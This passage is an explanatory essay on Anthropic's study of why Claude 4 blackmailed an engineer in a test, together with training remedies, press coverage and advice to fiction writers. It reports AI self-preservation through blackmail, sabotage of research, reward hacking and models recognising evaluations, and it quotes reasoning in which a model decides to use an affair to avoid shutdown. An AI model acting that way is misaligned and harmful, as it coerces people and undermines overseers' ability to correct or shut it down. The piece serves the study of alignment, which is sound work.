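Anthropic studied the blackmail itself. In Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's researchers considered three explanations for what Claude 4 had done:

- Training meant to make the model well behaved had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- Other training, such as training in technical skills, had spread bad habits.
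- Safety training had left gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now hold the third largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used conversations without tools, so the model had little practice at behaving well as an agent. They think it took the test prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI to do in such a story.

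To test this, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than as Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. In the formula, the new name seems to raise *w*. The result suggests that safety training had become partly attached to the character called Claude. It doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from, since none of them had to be based on a film villain.

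The team then tried to improve the model's picture of AIs in general. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, and then gave it ordinary conversation training. In the stories, AIs follow the principles in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The model misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than one that was not trained on the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

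A larger experiment combined stories with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but this result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic came closest to measuring that when it added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents, which cut misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI coping calmly with criticism or a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that mattered, or whether other stories about kind AIs would have worked too.

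The most efficient remedy used conversations rather than stories. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faces a moral dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Average misconduct in three tests, including the blackmail one, fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples where an AI in a similar test simply behaved well had lowered it only to 15%. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing it, whether or not the training text was fiction.

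None of these experiments removed stories about bad AIs from the training data, so they can't show that such stories caused the blackmail. Even if adding other material makes a model behave better, that doesn't show where it learned to behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

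### What the headlines said

Anthropic's shorter account for the general public, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and the failure of later training to correct it. It does not name science fiction as the source. But the company went further in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, where it said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its later training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

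Reporters turned this into a simpler story. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) appeared three days after the research. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) followed two days later. Both outlets had a basis for the claim, and Ars Technica quoted the words "most likely" in its second paragraph. But "internet text" also includes news, forum arguments and safety research. A reader who saw only the headlines also would not learn that Anthropic's own safety training had a gap, which the company could repair.

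The Next Web also wrote that Anthropic's new training stories put fictional AIs in situations like the one in the blackmail test, but the stories were deliberately about other things. Anthropic separately trained two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the test, so The Next Web may have confused the two methods. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail, but a zero means less for a model trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. The Next Web acknowledged that the explanation, though plausible, might be incomplete.

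### Other explanations for the blackmail

The hypothesis depends on both fiction and a gap in safety training, so the two explanations do not really compete. A model that had learned to behave well as an agent would not fall back on old plots, and one with no bad examples to fall back on might behave well even without that training. But one factor could matter much more than the other. If almost any pretrained model would blackmail the engineer unless trained not to, removing the films would achieve little. Blackmail is also common in stories and news about people, so a model could have learned it without any stories about AI.

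Another possibility is that the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers had limited Claude Opus 4's options and prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. An appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* quotes typical reasoning from a version of the test in which the prompt asked the model to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it could not do so if it were shut down, and that it should therefore use the affair. This follows the same logic as Stuart Russell's argument about fetching the coffee. A science-fiction writer similarly commented under Transformer's article that AIs in fiction resist being switched off because resisting makes sense from their point of view, and that real ones may do so for the same reason.

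The experiment with names counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because an agent that cared only about its goal should behave the same whatever its name is. But perhaps the goal supplies the motive and the character determines how far the model will go. The model's written reasoning can't settle the matter, because a model imitating a fictional AI would probably imitate that AI's reasoning too.

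A third explanation is that later training taught the model to get results by any available means. Earlier experiments at Anthropic had shown that learning to hack rewards can lead to wider misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues reject this explanation for the blackmail because misconduct fell slightly when they put a small model through a reduced version of later training. But that version concentrated on safety, so it is weak evidence about what months of training on programming tasks might do. They have therefore ruled out this explanation less firmly than their first. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that.

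In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the AI researcher Owain Evans takes a position between these views. He currently guesses that most of a model's sophisticated behaviour comes from the characters it plays. But he thinks reward hacking may be a sign of a separate drive to score well in training, which the assistant character has not fully absorbed. That would fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, a plot that few films have.

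Before either study, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had argued that later training matters much more than pretraining. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* pointed out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and hardly at all like the Terminator. It also described an Anthropic experiment in which documents claiming that Claude often hacks rewards made a model do so more, though even simple later training sharply reduced the effect. The group expected the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies spent more on later training.

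Tice and colleagues' results weaken this argument because differences from pretraining survived further training in their models, but that training was much lighter than a leading company's. *Alignment Pretraining* has since appeared as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A commenter on Hacker News pointed to related research in which Anthropic trained open models from the Llama and Qwen families on documents about invented values, to see how those values shaped their answers to loosely related questions. This research extends the method beyond Claude, but it comes from the same company and does not test whether films about rogue AI do harm.

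### Should authors write differently?

Even if these stories do make models worse, a rough calculation suggests that a single novelist has little reason to stop writing them. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens. The bad documents that Tice and colleagues spread through the main part of training came to 5 billion tokens, or about 38,000 such novels, in a model much smaller than commercial ones. These documents raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points on one set of scenarios and had no effect on the other.

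The AI Futures Project similarly calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the numbers support it. The calculation does understate the influence of the most famous plots, because thousands of reviews, recaps and jokes repeat the story of *The Terminator*, and nobody can withdraw them now.

Not writing about rogue AI would also have drawbacks. Warnings help people notice problems, and a model that knew nothing about misaligned AI would be little help to anyone trying to prevent it. The AI Futures Project argues that if training on such writing proves to be a serious problem, companies should clean their training data instead of expecting everybody to stop discussing the subject.

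Companies could leave stories about AI villains out of the training data, or label them as bad examples so that a model learns about them without copying them. Evans's research suggests that filtering has limits, because a model can combine individually harmless details into a picture of a harmful character. Companies could also add good examples. Tice and colleagues found that this worked much better than filtering, though it lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for hopeful AI fiction.

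Researchers have more reason than novelists to be careful about what they publish. The best-documented case of a commercial model copying a misaligned AI came from research transcripts about Claude, which a later Claude could easily treat as a description of itself. Published tests can also teach models to recognise when they are being tested. According to Transformer, Redwood Research found that Sonnet 4 recognised certain tests less than 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, probably because its training had exposed it to similar tests. Researchers can still publish such material if they label it clearly enough for companies to exclude it from training data.

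Novelists who want to help can still write stories in which things go wrong. In many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues, an AI considers a bad action, sees why it would be useful, and decides against it. For example, HAL could read the astronauts' lips and work out how to kill them, but then tell them about its secret orders instead.
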